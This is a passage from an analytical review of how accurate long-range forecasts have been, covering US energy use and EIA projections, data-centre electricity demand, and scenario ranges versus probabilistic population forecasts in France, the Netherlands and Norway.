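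The economists Hudson and Jorgenson studied the effect of higher prices in *Energy Prices and the U.S. Economy, 1972-1976*. They forecast energy use econometrically, by estimating from past data how it varies with prices, incomes and other quantities, and then projecting it from those relations. In a 1979 forecast, they assumed that by 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both assumptions were about right, but their forecast of energy use, 168 exajoules, was more than 60% too high.

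Wrong price assumptions cannot explain this error, so the assumed relation between price and consumption must have been wrong. Later analysts led by Alan Sanstad tested similar forecasts from 1980 by changing the assumed prices until the models gave the right consumption for 2000. The prices they needed were several times higher than the actual ones. They concluded that the models could not represent technical change caused by the economy, such as manufacturers designing more efficient refrigerators because electricity has become expensive.

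Comparisons of forecasting methods also gave little evidence that complex methods were more accurate. William Huss studied the forecasts of electric utilities from 1972 to 1982 and found that econometric methods did not outperform trend extrapolation and judgment in any sector. He had more success combining forecasts, because the errors of different methods partly offset each other. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, spent several years and millions of dollars on a study of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main assumptions, so the large model had added very little to its inputs.

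### Accurate totals from inaccurate parts

A few forecasts did much better, though not always for good reasons. In 1963 Hans Landsberg and two colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute, published projections of American demand for all major resources up to 2000. Their energy figure for 1980 was about right. They had assumed steady growth, equivalent to about 2.8% a year from actual use in 1960, which matches the average rate in EIA's figures for 1960 to 1980. But consumption grew by more than 4% a year in the 1960s and by 1.4% a year in the 1970s. Landsberg and his colleagues got close to the 1980 total because their failure to foresee the boom offset their failure to foresee the slowdown.

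The study's projection for 1980 matched actual energy use by luck, so anyone who checked it that year would have had good reason to trust its figure for 2000. That figure, 141 exajoules, was about 36% too high because growth after 1980 stayed close to its new, lower rate. Landsberg did not take credit for the match. Looking back two decades later, he wrote that a forecaster is a "captive of the time of writing or calculating".

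The physicist Amory Lovins came closest for 2000 among the forecasts that Craig and colleagues discuss. In a 1976 article he described a "soft path" on which the United States would use energy far more efficiently and move from fossil and nuclear fuels to renewable ones. His total for 2000 was almost exactly right. The direction was wrong, however, since his scenario had energy use falling by the end of the century, and it was actually rising by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. So was the mix of fuels. Lovins had renewables supplying 26% of energy in 2000 and nuclear power none. Renewables supplied 7%, nuclear plants were still running, and the country still depended mainly on oil and gas. (The percentages that Craig and colleagues give for the fuels do not add up to 100, so they are only a rough guide.)

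Lovins based his argument on many engineering calculations of how much energy people could save, and he was right that the savings were possible. But he was describing a future he wanted the country to choose. His accuracy for one year is weak evidence that he could forecast well, because when dozens of forecasters publish a wide range of figures, at least one is likely to be close.

The Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, for example, published a "zero energy growth" scenario in 1974, in which consumption would gradually stop rising. Its figure for 2000 was 106 exajoules, within 2% of the outcome. Lane called this scenario "a real break with our accustomed way of living" and left it out when averaging the conservation-oriented forecasts. Americans reached the same level without any such break. The scenario was too high for most of the period, by 22% in 1985, and matched the outcome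 only because actual consumption was growing faster by the end of the 1990s.

### What changed after 1973

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States. EIA's *U.S. energy intensity projected to continue its steady decline through 2040* (2013) reports that American energy prices had previously fluctuated by only about 3% from year to year. In 1974 they rose by 56%. A second oil shock followed in 1979. Consumers and firms began buying more efficient equipment, and the government set efficiency standards for vehicles.

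EIA's data on energy use and energy intensity make it possible to separate this change from the slowdown of the economy. The annual growth rates were:

| Period | Economic output | Energy intensity | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | +3.9% | −0.5% | +3.4% |
| 1970–2000 | +3.3% | −2.0% | +1.3% |

If economic growth and energy intensity had both followed their 1950–1970 trends, the United States would have used 196 exajoules in 2000, close to Dupree and West's figure. With actual economic growth but the old trend in intensity, it would have used 164 exajoules. So roughly a third of the overshoot came from expecting too much economic growth, and two-thirds from missing the faster fall in energy intensity.

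Energy prices hardly moved during the 1950s and 1960s, so even a careful fit to the data could not have revealed how people would respond if prices rose by half. Trend projections left prices out. Econometric models included them, but forecasters had to estimate the response from small price changes, over periods too short for people to replace their cars, furnaces and factories.

Price and efficiency probably don't fully explain the overshoot. EIA also points to a shift in the economy away from energy-intensive industries. Its figures show that energy intensity fell by about 3.5% a year from 1980 to 1986, which fits a delayed response to the oil shocks, and by less than 1% a year over the next decade, after energy had become cheaper. But from 1996 to 2000 it fell by about 3% a year, which is hard to attribute to high prices because Americans were spending a smaller share of national income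 on energy than in 1970. The embargo marks a structural break, a lasting change in a relation that forecasters had assumed to be constant, but the relation did not settle at a new constant rate afterward.

Forecasters who allowed for a response did better. Allen, Cooper and colleagues (1976), in *U.S. Energy and Economic Growth, 1975–2010*, assumed rising prices, more efficient technology and slower economic growth. They projected that energy use in 2000 would be 107 to 133 exajoules, and actual use was just below the low end. They expected energy intensity to fall by at most a third between 1975 and 2000, but it fell by about 40%. Their total was close partly because they also underestimated the population, projecting 245 to 254 million people when EIA's figures imply about 282 million. Like Starr, they expected electricity to take about half of all energy.

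Two 1979 studies, one led by Sam Schurr and the other chaired by Landsberg, also projected slower growth because of higher prices and better efficiency. Joskow (2003) judged in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* that both had held up very well. Landsberg's group assumed in its internal discussions that oil prices would double by 2000, to the equivalent of $40 to $60 a barrel in 2002 dollars, but the actual price was closer to $25. These forecasters correctly expected Americans to use energy more sparingly, but overestimated how high prices would have to rise for that to happen.

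### Can a forecast be useful without being accurate?

Craig and colleagues object to judging long-range energy forecasts mainly by their accuracy. They list seven uses for such forecasts, including organising data, training planners and exploring the consequences of a choice, and accurate prediction is not among them. They argue that nobody can validate a long-range energy model the way one can validate a calculation of a satellite's orbit, because the economic relations in the model don't stay constant. They think it matters more whether a forecast helps people make decisions when it is new.

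A forecast can also change the outcome. If officials predict a shortage and people respond by saving energy, the shortage may never happen, and the forecast will look wrong because people acted on it.

The high projections may have helped to bring about the lower consumption that made them wrong. In 1974 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the US president, proposed eliminating half of the projected growth in energy use through conservation. Researchers who interviewed people involved in energy policy also concluded that some of the forecasts had influenced it.

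But this can excuse only a small part of the error. Dupree and West published less than a year before the embargo, and the jump in prices gave people a much stronger reason to save energy than a government report did. High forecasts also encouraged construction. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power plants with a forecast of rapidly growing electricity demand. Utilities ordered reactors partly because of such optimism, and by the 1980s new orders had vanished. If forecasts that encourage construction affect consumption at all, they should push it up towards the forecast level.

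The argument works better for the low forecasts, but there it reduces the credit for accuracy rather than the blame for error. California's analysis of air conditioning and other uses led to state and later federal efficiency laws, which helped produce the slow growth the Commission had expected. Lovins influenced policy too. If people acted on these forecasts, their accuracy reflects persuasion as well as foresight.

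How accurate a forecast needs to be also depends on its use. In the 1960s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios that included political limits on oil production. They didn't know whether or when an embargo would come, but managers who had thought about the possibility could respond faster in 1973, so being wrong about the date mattered little. A utility deciding how many power stations to build needs a figure for demand, and organising the data well doesn't make a projection that is 90% too high useful to it. Craig and colleagues themselves found that forecasters had consistently underestimated their uncertainty. Wanting to start a discussion doesn't excuse this false confidence, because a forecaster can start one with a wide range.

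Readers at the time could not easily tell which forecasts deserved attention. In a survey, nearly 200 energy experts graded the studies of the 1970s from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for quality, while those who favoured conservation gave him an A−. Both groups gave an A to the 1979 study that Landsberg chaired, but only a D for the attention it received.

Forecasters seldom checked old forecasts, though doing so would have given readers better evidence than the experts' opinions. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (Koomey, Craig and colleagues, 2003) presents Landsberg's review of his own 1963 study as a rare example worth following.

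## Have energy projections improved since 1982?

EIA has projected American energy use in its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982, changing its model once, in 1994. No other energy agency has such a long and consistent record. EIA's projections of total consumption have not steadily improved. They were accurate until the late 1990s, far too high for about ten years, and then accurate again. These swings in accuracy followed changes in the growth rate of American energy use more than changes in EIA's methods.

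### Total consumption

O'Neill and Desai compared the editions from 1982 to 2002 at fixed lead times of three, five and seven years and found no improvement. The 1994 model represented many individual technologies that the old one had left out, but its projections were no more accurate. Across the editions, errors in total consumption averaged about 2% up to nine years ahead and 3% to 4% at 10 to 13 years. Year-to-year fluctuations accounted for about one percentage point of these errors.

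EIA's own figures from that time were similarly good. Sánchez (2003), in *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, put the average error for total consumption at 2.1%. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) the figure was 9.2%. Some of this increase came from longer lead times, since more of the distant target years had passed by 2022. The tables in the 2022 review make it possible to hold the lead time fixed:

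| Edition | Error five years later | Error ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | −2.2% | −0.1% |
| 1997 | +2.3% | +4.5% |
| 2000 | +5.0% | +13.6% |
| 2003 | +10.1% | +21.7% |
| 2006 | +12.1% | +18.1% |
| 2009 | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 2012 | −0.1% | – |

For the 18 editions from 1994 to 2011, the mean absolute percentage error after ten years was 12%, at least three times what O'Neill and Desai found at similar lead times. Sixteen of the 18 projections were too high.

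In the 2003 edition, EIA projected that US energy consumption would grow by 1.8% a year until 2013, about the same rate as between 1993 and 2000. Instead, consumption fell slightly, from 97.6 quadrillion British thermal units in 2002 to 97.2 quadrillion in 2013. The forecasters were slow to adjust, which was another case of assumption drag. Consumption grew by only 0.3% a year between 2000 and 2007, but the 2007 edition still projected growth of more than 1% a year over the following decade.

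EIA described the same pattern in its review of March 2026. Consumption stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s even though the population grew, but the forecasters projected growth in edition after edition. They eventually changed their assumption. In the 2009 edition they projected growth of only 0.3% a year, and their projections from 2012 to 2014 were within 2% of actual consumption in 2019. The same projections were 6% to 8% too high for 2020, because people travelled and worked less during the pandemic.

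### Output and intensity

The early projections looked good partly because errors in economic output and energy intensity cancelled. O'Neill and Desai traced these errors to EIA's starting values and its projected trends. EIA started from GDP estimates that were too low by later measurements, which made its starting value for intensity too high. It then projected faster GDP growth and a faster fall in intensity than occurred. For the first few years the baseline error was larger, so projected GDP was too low and intensity too high. From about seven years ahead the trend error outweighed it, making projected GDP too high and intensity too low.

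O'Neill and Desai found that EIA's projections of energy intensity were far too low at long lead times. EIA's later reviews seem to contradict this. They report that the reference case typically overestimates intensity, and in the 2022 review the intensity projections were too high in 96% of comparisons.

Both findings are correct because they cover different editions. Only editions from the 1980s and early 1990s were old enough for O'Neill and Desai to check their ten-year projections. In those editions, EIA expected intensity to keep falling quickly, but it fell slowly for a decade after energy became cheap in 1986. O'Neill and Desai could not tell whether EIA had projected prices that were too high, overestimated how much people respond to prices and incomes, or expected too much from efficient equipment. EIA's 2022 review starts with the 1994 edition. Soon after that edition, intensity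 began to fall quickly again, which the forecasters of the 1990s had not expected.

Much of the rest comes from errors in the starting values. The 1994 edition put intensity 12.8% too high in 1993, the first year it covered. EIA attributes its overestimates of intensity to laws passed after each edition, but those laws can't explain an error in the first year. Elsewhere in the review, EIA notes that changes in how GDP is measured affect these comparisons. In all five editions from 2007 to 2011, the intensity error was smaller after ten years than in the first year. These editions projected a slightly faster fall in intensity than actually occurred, although nearly every comparison counts as an overestimate.

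O'Neill and Desai warned in 2003 that the errors in output and intensity might stop cancelling. They quoted Hans Landsberg's verdict on his own 1963 projections: "Nor can you bank on offsetting errors." That year's edition proved them right. In it, EIA had the economy growing by 43% between 2002 and 2013, and it actually grew by 23%. EIA also projected too small a fall in intensity. The two errors multiplied:

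$$\underbrace{\frac{1.43}{1.23}}_{\text{output}} \times \underbrace{1.05}_{\text{intensity}} \approx 1.22$$

so growth in energy use was 22% too high over the period. About three-quarters of the overshoot came from economic growth and a quarter from intensity.

### How much of the error came from the rule on laws?

Some of EIA's errors come from its rule of assuming that current laws stay unchanged, rather than from bad judgement. In its 2026 review, EIA lists later fuel economy and appliance standards, building codes and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 among the reasons consumption grew less than projected.

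EIA's rule of leaving out new laws can explain only a small part of the error in the 2003 edition. New efficiency laws mainly affect energy intensity, which accounted for about a quarter of the overshoot, and technical progress and the shift towards less energy-intensive industries also contributed to that quarter. EIA buys its projections of economic growth from an outside firm, and these were too high mainly because of the 2008 financial crisis and the weak recovery. Few economists predicted the crisis, so it would be harsh to call this bad judgement. But the rule did not cause the error in growth, and a user who allowed for new laws would still have expected far too much consumption.

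The rule mattered much more for wind power. American wind farms relied on a federal tax credit that Congress repeatedly extended shortly before or after it was due to expire. Each time, EIA had to assume that the credit would end. In the 2010 edition, wind generation rises from 73 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009 to 197 billion in 2013, then almost stops growing, reaching 199 billion in 2021. The projection was, if anything, too high until 2013, but actual generation in 2021 was 380 billion. The sudden halt after 2013 is what one would expect if the model assumed the subsidy would run out.

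The rule does not explain why EIA missed the shale boom. Around 2008, drillers became much better at extracting gas from shale, a dense rock that had been too expensive to exploit. They drilled longer horizontal wells and improved hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid. In some years, gas production exceeded even EIA's projections for a case with unusually abundant supply.

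### Coal, gas, oil and renewables

Shale gas upset EIA's projections for other fuels too. Cheap gas displaced coal in power stations during the 2010s, and environmental rules contributed to further closures in the 2020s. The 2022 review allows a comparison between the 2007 edition's projections of electricity generation in 2021 and the outcome, in billions of kilowatt-hours:

| Source | Projected | Actual | Error |
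|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,554 | 899 | +184% |
| Natural gas | 1,053 | 1,575 | −33% |
| Nuclear | 886 | 778 | +14% |
| Hydroelectric | 307 | 260 | +18% |
| Wind | 51 | 380 | −86% |
| These five together | 4,851 | 3,892 | +25% |

This projection would have badly misled a company that built coal plants because of it, though the error in the total was much smaller. The coal and gas errors had a common cause, so they are weaker evidence of general incompetence than two unrelated errors would be.

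Oil producers adopted the same drilling methods. In every edition from 1998 to 2018, EIA projected that the United States would import more petroleum than it exported through 2020. The country became a net exporter in late 2019. EIA reports an average error of 487% for net petroleum imports, but this figure means little because actual net imports passed through zero, and even a small miss is a huge percentage of a number close to zero.

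EIA's wind projections did improve at a fixed lead time. The projection for five years ahead was 65% too low in the 2007 edition, 39% too low in the 2012 edition and 14% too high in the 2016 edition. EIA substantially revised its modelling of renewables from 2015 onwards. Three editions are not many, but the change is large, and the wind projections for 2021 in the 2017 and 2018 editions were within about 1% of the actual figure.

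The International Energy Agency (IEA) made similar errors in its global projections, published in the *World Energy Outlook*. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, found that the IEA projected about 100 gigawatts of solar capacity for 2030 in its 2006 edition and more than 500 gigawatts in its 2014 edition. The IEA kept raising its projections, and installed capacity kept exceeding them. Wind farms generated 635 billion kilowatt-hours worldwide in 2013, about seven years earlier than the IEA had projected in 2006. The IEA also more than doubled its projection of wind generation in 2030, from 1,132 billion kilowatt-hours in the 2006 edition to 2,535 billion in the 2015 edition.

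The assumption that laws would stay the same probably doesn't fully explain the upward revisions, which continued even though the IEA's later central scenarios include planned policies as well as existing ones. Forecasters seem to have repeatedly underestimated how quickly solar panels and wind turbines would become cheaper, and how many more people would buy them as a result. But Paltsev pointed out in 2016 that growth from a small base may not continue at the same pace, because electricity grids have trouble absorbing intermittent power and governments may withdraw subsidies.

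The IEA's projections of total energy demand were much better, as one would expect for a total. Its first outlook, in 1994, was only about 10% off for 2010, although the IEA had not foreseen China's rapid growth or the 2008 recession.

### Would assuming no change have worked better?

Kaack and colleagues compared EIA's reference case with a no-change forecast, which assumed that each of 18 quantities, including fuel prices, electricity sales and oil production, would stay at its latest value. For editions from 2003 to 2014 and outcomes up to 2015, the no-change forecast was more accurate than EIA's for 10 of the 18 quantities.

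Kaack and colleagues also drew a straight line through the last seven years of data and extended it. These extrapolations were more accurate than EIA's projections for eight quantities, by a statistically significant margin. But the researchers had chosen seven years because that length worked best in the period they were testing, so a forecaster in 2003 would not have known to use it.

The no-change result depends on the period too, as they acknowledge. Many energy trends had just flattened or reversed. For total consumption, EIA's tables make it possible to extend the comparison to every edition from 1994 to 2011, using the value in each edition's first year as the no-change forecast for ten years after its date:

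| Editions | Average error, EIA | Average error, no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | 1.8% | 10.1% |
| 1998–2011 | 15.3% | 1.6% |

EIA's projections were more accurate than an assumption of no change in all four of the early editions and less accurate in all fourteen of the later ones. Anyone choosing between the two methods in 1998 based on past accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. For population, by contrast, assuming no change was consistently inaccurate because the number of adults was already growing.

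Keeping a projection close to the current value doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as oil prices show. In its 2004 edition, EIA projected that oil would cost slightly less in 2008 than in 2003, and the projection was 70% too low. In its 2012 edition, it projected that the 2016 price would be somewhat above the 2011 price, and the projection was more than three times the actual price. Paltsev found that IEA's oil price projections also mostly followed the price in the year before publication.

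### Why correcting for past bias failed

Kaack and colleagues adjusted EIA's projections for the median of its past errors, for example by lowering projections for quantities that EIA had usually projected too high. The adjustment made the projections worse for most quantities and improved them only for coal production and household energy use.

Sánchez reported in 2003 that EIA had underestimated electricity sales for every year in every edition of its projections published between 1994 and 2001, by a little under 3% on average. She suggested that the spread of computers and consumer electronics, the growth of the internet and the deregulation of power generation might help explain this. Sales stopped growing a few years later, and in the 2022 review EIA's projections of them were too high in 70% of comparisons, although a careful user of Sánchez's results would have concluded that the projections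 should be higher.

Researchers found the same kind of bias in total demand just as it was disappearing. Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2008), in *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, studied 22 years of projections and found that EIA had underestimated demand by an average of 2% a year at lead times of one to five years. For individual fuels and sectors, the bias reached 7% a year. They first removed the effects of errors in GDP, oil prices and the weather, so their figure measures the model's error when its inputs are right. That is more useful to EIA's modellers than to someone reading a new projection, who does not yet know how wrong its GDP figure is. EIA's 2008 projection for 2013 was 8.4% too high, and raising it by 2% to correct for the bias would have made it 10.6% too high.

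Biases in particular sectors were no more dependable. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found no improvement within any sector over two decades, and the error in the five-year totals was small only because overestimates for industry offset underestimates for transport. These errors stopped offsetting each other in the 2000s. The 2003 edition's projections for 2013 were too high in all four sectors: 32% for transport, 22% for industry, 17% for commercial buildings and 10% for households. A user who had raised the transport projection by 4.5% to correct for the earlier bias would have increased its error to about 38%.

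Some of the bias may have been deliberate. Auffhammer (2007), in *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*, found strong evidence that EIA's errors in GDP, energy intensity and fuel prices fit a forecaster who considers errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. An agency might reasonably prefer to project too much demand rather than too little, because blackouts are worse than idle power stations. But a deliberate preference is hard to distinguish from a persistent mistake, and the reversals in electricity and transport look more like mistakes.

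Correcting projections for past bias fails when the bias was specific to one period. EIA underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s because it projected too little growth, and overestimated them later because it kept projecting growth after sales had levelled off. The size of past errors is a better guide to future errors than their direction, since forecasters who have missed one change in trend are likely to miss others.

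### Electricity for data centres

Data centres are the energy case closest to AI. Their electricity use depends on how much computing people buy and how efficient the computers are, and forecasters have found both hard to predict.

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that it was reasonable to expect the digital economy to take half of all American electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that Huber and Mills had overestimated the internet's existing electricity use about eightfold. A decade after the article, data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity. Huber and Mills were right that people would do vastly more computing, but their projection failed because it started from an inflated baseline and because computers became much more efficient.

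Efficiency gains were even more important in the 2010s. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the computing done in the world's data centres grew about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. Electricity per unit of computing fell by about 84% (1.06/6.5 ≈ 0.16) because companies bought more efficient servers, ran several tasks on each machine and moved work from small server rooms to large, efficiently cooled facilities. Someone who projected the growth in computing correctly but assumed constant efficiency would have projected about six times as much electricity use as actually occurred.

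In 2016, researchers at the Berkeley laboratory projected that American data centres would use 73 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, barely more than in 2014. In their next report, in December 2024, they estimated that use had grown 18% a year, from 76 billion in 2018 to 176 billion in 2023. They attributed much of the increase to servers with the specialised chips used for AI, and projected use of 325 to 580 billion in 2028. As with total energy consumption, the forecasters had begun to assume slow growth shortly before fast growth resumed.

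After 15 nearly flat years, US electricity demand grew by 2.1% a year over the five years before the 2026 outlook, according to the American Public Power Association. EIA now projects growth of 0.9% to 1.6% a year until 2050, with data centres a major factor. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers alone will use between 446 and 818 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050. The top of this range is about a fifth of all the electricity Americans used in 2025.

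The high figure comes from a case in which the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050. Utility Dive reported that EIA assumed for this case that computing efficiency would improve no faster than it has historically. That may well be reasonable, but if electricity per unit of computing fell by an extra 3% a year from 2026, the same amount of computing would need only about half as much electricity in 2050 (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48). Cheaper computing would probably lead people to use more of it, offsetting some of the saving.

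Over 25 years, the range from 446 to 818 billion corresponds to a difference of only about 2.5 percentage points in annual growth. The growth rate of data-centre electricity use has changed by much more than that within a decade, so the range is probably too narrow to be read as covering most of what could happen.

EIA's two-year forecasts have also changed. In January 2026 it expected US electricity consumption to rise by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to w.media's *Data centers drive US electricity demand to new record* (2026). Figures from a later forecast, in the Arizona Daily Star, imply growth of about 1.8% in each year. By then there was a pause in connecting new data centres to the grid in Texas. The two forecasts differ by less than half a percent for the level of consumption in 2027, but only the January forecast shows growth accelerating, and that difference matters far more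 to anyone extending the trend to 2050.

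## How often did outcomes fall inside the published ranges?

Most agencies that project population or energy use publish a high and a low figure beside the central one, and many readers assume the outcome will probably fall between them. The UN's ranges contained most outcomes for the world but far fewer for its regions. Only about one in seven outcomes for American energy fell inside the range. Forecasts with stated probabilities have done better where anyone has checked them, but in Norway unexpected immigration pushed the population well above the range.

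### High and low scenarios

*Beyond Six Billion* (National Research Council, 2000) compared the UN's high and low projections from nine rounds published since 1960 with the actual populations of 1965 to 1995. The range contained the world total in 70% of cases, but only about half the time for projections 5 or 10 years ahead and almost always for those 15 or more years ahead. For seven world regions, the range contained the actual population less than 20% of the time at 5 years and about 40% of the time at 20 years or more.

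The ranges contained the outcome more often at longer horizons, even though forecasting is harder there, probably because the UN varied only fertility. After five years, a different birth rate has changed only the number of children under five, so the high and low totals are still close together. By then the central projection may already be wrong because it started from an inaccurate population estimate, and none of the scenarios allowed for that. Over longer periods, the assumed differences in fertility add up, and the range becomes wide enough to cover such errors.

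The 70% figure is less reliable than it looks because the nine rounds cover many of the same years, so a single mistake about the world's population can put several projections out of range at once.

EIA's scenarios did much worse. Kaack and colleagues took the highest and lowest scenario for each of 18 quantities in the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. The range between them contained the outcome only 14% of the time at lead times of two to nine years. Most of EIA's scenarios change only one assumption, such as the oil price or the rate of economic growth, so they stay closer to the reference case than a future in which several things change at once. Still, EIA wrote in its 2017 outlook that it uses these scenarios to address the uncertainty of its projections. The range was also much wider in some editions than in others, partly because EIA published more scenarios in some years.

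### Why a scenario range has no single probability

The National Research Council argued that no single probability assigned to such a range afterwards can be right. A high scenario usually assumes that births will be high in every country and every year. But some countries have more births than expected while others have fewer, and a year with more births than expected may follow one with fewer. How much these errors cancel depends on the quantity, so the same pair of scenarios can be too wide for one quantity and too narrow for another.

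The panel's clearest example came from the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050. The high and low scenarios differed from the central one by 26% for the working-age population and 27% for people aged 65 and over, but by only 3% for the old-age dependency ratio, which compares the sizes of these two groups. The high scenario combined high fertility, low mortality and high immigration, which enlarged both groups by about the same proportion and left the ratio almost unchanged.

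But if the number of old people reached the top of its range while the working-age population came out exactly as projected, there would be 27% more old people per worker than projected, and the cost of a pension system depends largely on that ratio. The 3% range makes sense only if errors in the two projections nearly always move together, which the bureau had apparently not investigated.

The Social Security Administration's actuaries instead combined high fertility with high mortality, which gave a wide range for the dependency ratio and a narrow one for total population. Each agency's scenarios suited one quantity and greatly understated the uncertainty in the other.

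The same problem arises over time. A range wide enough to contain fertility in almost any single year is too wide for average fertility over several decades, because high and low years partly offset each other. For the United States, the range for the long-run average needs to be only about 60% as wide.

It also arises when countries are added together. The panel built its own 95% intervals from the errors in four UN projections made between 1973 and 1994. It simulated 10,000 futures, with errors partly correlated within each region and only slightly between regions. The table compares the full width of these intervals with that of the UN's high–low ranges for projections 50 years ahead, both as a percentage of the central projection.

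| | Panel's 95% interval | UN high–low range |
|---|---|---|
| Large countries (median of 13) | 73% | 31% |
| Regions (median of 10) | 45% | 32% |
| World | 22% | 32% |

The UN's range was about equally wide at every level, although country errors are much larger than world errors. It was wider than the panel's 95% interval for the world, but less than half as wide as the panel's interval for a typical large country. Anyone who trusted the range because of its record on the world total would therefore have been far too confident about a single country.

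Scenarios that combine several extreme assumptions can also be much less likely than they look. If fertility, survival and migration each have an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding the high assumption, the chance that all three do is about 1 in 64,000. In practice they aren't fully independent, so the true figure would differ, and a forecaster has to estimate the correlations before giving the combined scenario a probability.

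### Probability forecasts of population

A forecaster can avoid these inconsistencies by simulating many possible futures. The computer draws random paths for future birth rates, death rates and migration, then runs the cohort-component calculation on each set. After thousands of runs, the middle 80% of the simulated populations form an 80% prediction interval. The ranges for a country's total population, dependency ratio and number of schoolchildren can all come from the same simulations, so they are consistent with each other. They are reliable only if the forecaster makes good assumptions about how much each rate varies and how closely the rates move together.

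Statistics Netherlands pioneered official probabilistic population forecasts in the late 1990s. The UN published its first for all countries in 2014, using a method that the statistician Adrian Raftery and his colleagues had described in 2012. The method draws each country's future fertility and life expectancy at random, based partly on that country's history and partly on the histories of other countries. This helps with countries whose records are short or whose fertility has only begun to fall. The method is Bayesian, which means that it treats probabilities as degrees of belief and can combine data with expert judgement. The 2014 forecasts took migration from the UN's central projection instead of drawing it at random, so they left out uncertainty about migration, which is one of the main sources of error for individual countries.

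Raftery's team tested the method by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and forecasting the populations of 159 countries up to 2010. About 80% of outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals, and about 95% fell inside the 95% intervals. This is encouraging, but Keilman pointed out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2020) that populations in the same region tend to depart from forecasts together, so 159 countries provide much less evidence than 159 independent cases would. The team also designed the method after the test period had ended, so they knew things that a forecaster in 1990 could not have.

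Forecasters can also disagree widely about how uncertain they should be. Two teams published 80% intervals for the population of France, one giving 56.5 to 82.2 million 47 years ahead and the other 68.1 to 75.0 million 46 years ahead. The first interval is almost four times as wide as the second. At least one must be poorly calibrated, but nobody will know which until the middle of the century or later.

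### France, the Netherlands and Norway

A few probability forecasts are old enough to check against what happened. Keilman scored five of them, covering three countries. He believed this was the first such evaluation of forecasts published before the outcomes were known. Three came from Uncertain Population of Europe, a project that simulated 3,000 futures for each of 18 countries, starting from 2003. The others were an official Dutch forecast starting from 2000 and a Norwegian one starting from 1996.

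He used several scoring rules, which reward a forecast for being close to the outcome and for having a narrow range. One of them takes the width of the interval and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. If a forecaster gives a range of 4.7 to 5.0 million and the population is 5.2 million, the score is 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.3. A range of 4.5 to 5.3 million would score 0.8.

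Keilman's scores for 2018 can be used to calculate how far each forecast was from the actual population. Widths and distances are percentages of the expected population, and the French figures are corrected for an error in the starting population.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Lead time | Width of interval | Distance from expected | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, official | 67% | 18 years | 6% | 1% | Yes |
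| Netherlands, European project | 80% | 15 years | 5% | 2% | Yes |
| France, European project | 80% | 15 years | 7% | 2% | Yes |
| Norway, 1996 start | 80% | 22 years | 15% | 12% | No |
| Norway, European project | 80% | 15 years | 6% | 8% | No |

Both Norwegian forecasts missed for the same reason. After the European Union expanded eastwards in the mid-2000s, many more workers moved to Norway from Poland, the Baltic states and other countries in the region than expected. The European project had tried to match the past volatility of migration, but Norway had never had an increase like this. The two misses therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence, and five forecasts are far too few to tell whether 80% was the right probability.

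The Dutch forecasts would have looked worse if Keilman had scored them earlier, because the actual population was outside both intervals for a few years up to 2011 and then moved back inside. Successive years of a single forecast are not independent, and coverage in any one year depends partly on luck.

The main problem with the French forecast was its starting population. The forecasters used 59.6 million people for 2003, which the French statistical office later revised to 60.1 million. The difference was less than 1%, but intervals for the first few years are very narrow, so the forecast scored extremely badly from the start. When Keilman raised the whole interval by the missing 467,000 people, most of the problem disappeared. All 3,000 simulations had started from the same population, as though the forecasters knew it exactly. Drawing the starting population at random too would have widened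 the early intervals.

Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, separated the errors in a probability forecast for Norway from 2003 to 2023 into errors in births, deaths and migration. They inferred the predicted numbers for each from changes in the simulated size of selected age groups. Forecasts of net migration were systematically less accurate than those of births or deaths. At a lead time of 20 years, birth forecasts were more accurate than forecasts of deaths among people aged 80 and over, but less accurate than forecasts of deaths below 75. Beyond 20 years, birth forecasts seemed to deteriorate much faster than forecasts of deaths at particular ages.

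So the simulations worked reasonably well for total population as long as migration stayed near its historical pattern.

### How often errors are extreme

Norway's population in 2018 was about three standard deviations above what the European project had expected. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the centre and 95% within two. An error of three or more standard deviations should happen only about once in 370 cases. Errors this large are much more common than that relative to the ranges forecasters publish.

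*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) examined the errors in past forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. More outcomes lay far from the forecasts than a normal distribution would predict. A triangular distribution did even worse, because it gives no probability to outcomes beyond its limits. Many analysts use it because it needs only a low, a central and a high value.

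Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, described the calculation in more detail. He took the published low, central and high figures and assumed that forecasters meant the range between low and high to have a 68% chance of containing the outcome. Half of the range is then one standard deviation, and the size of an error in these units is

$$x = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{central}}{(\text{high} - \text{low})/2}.$$

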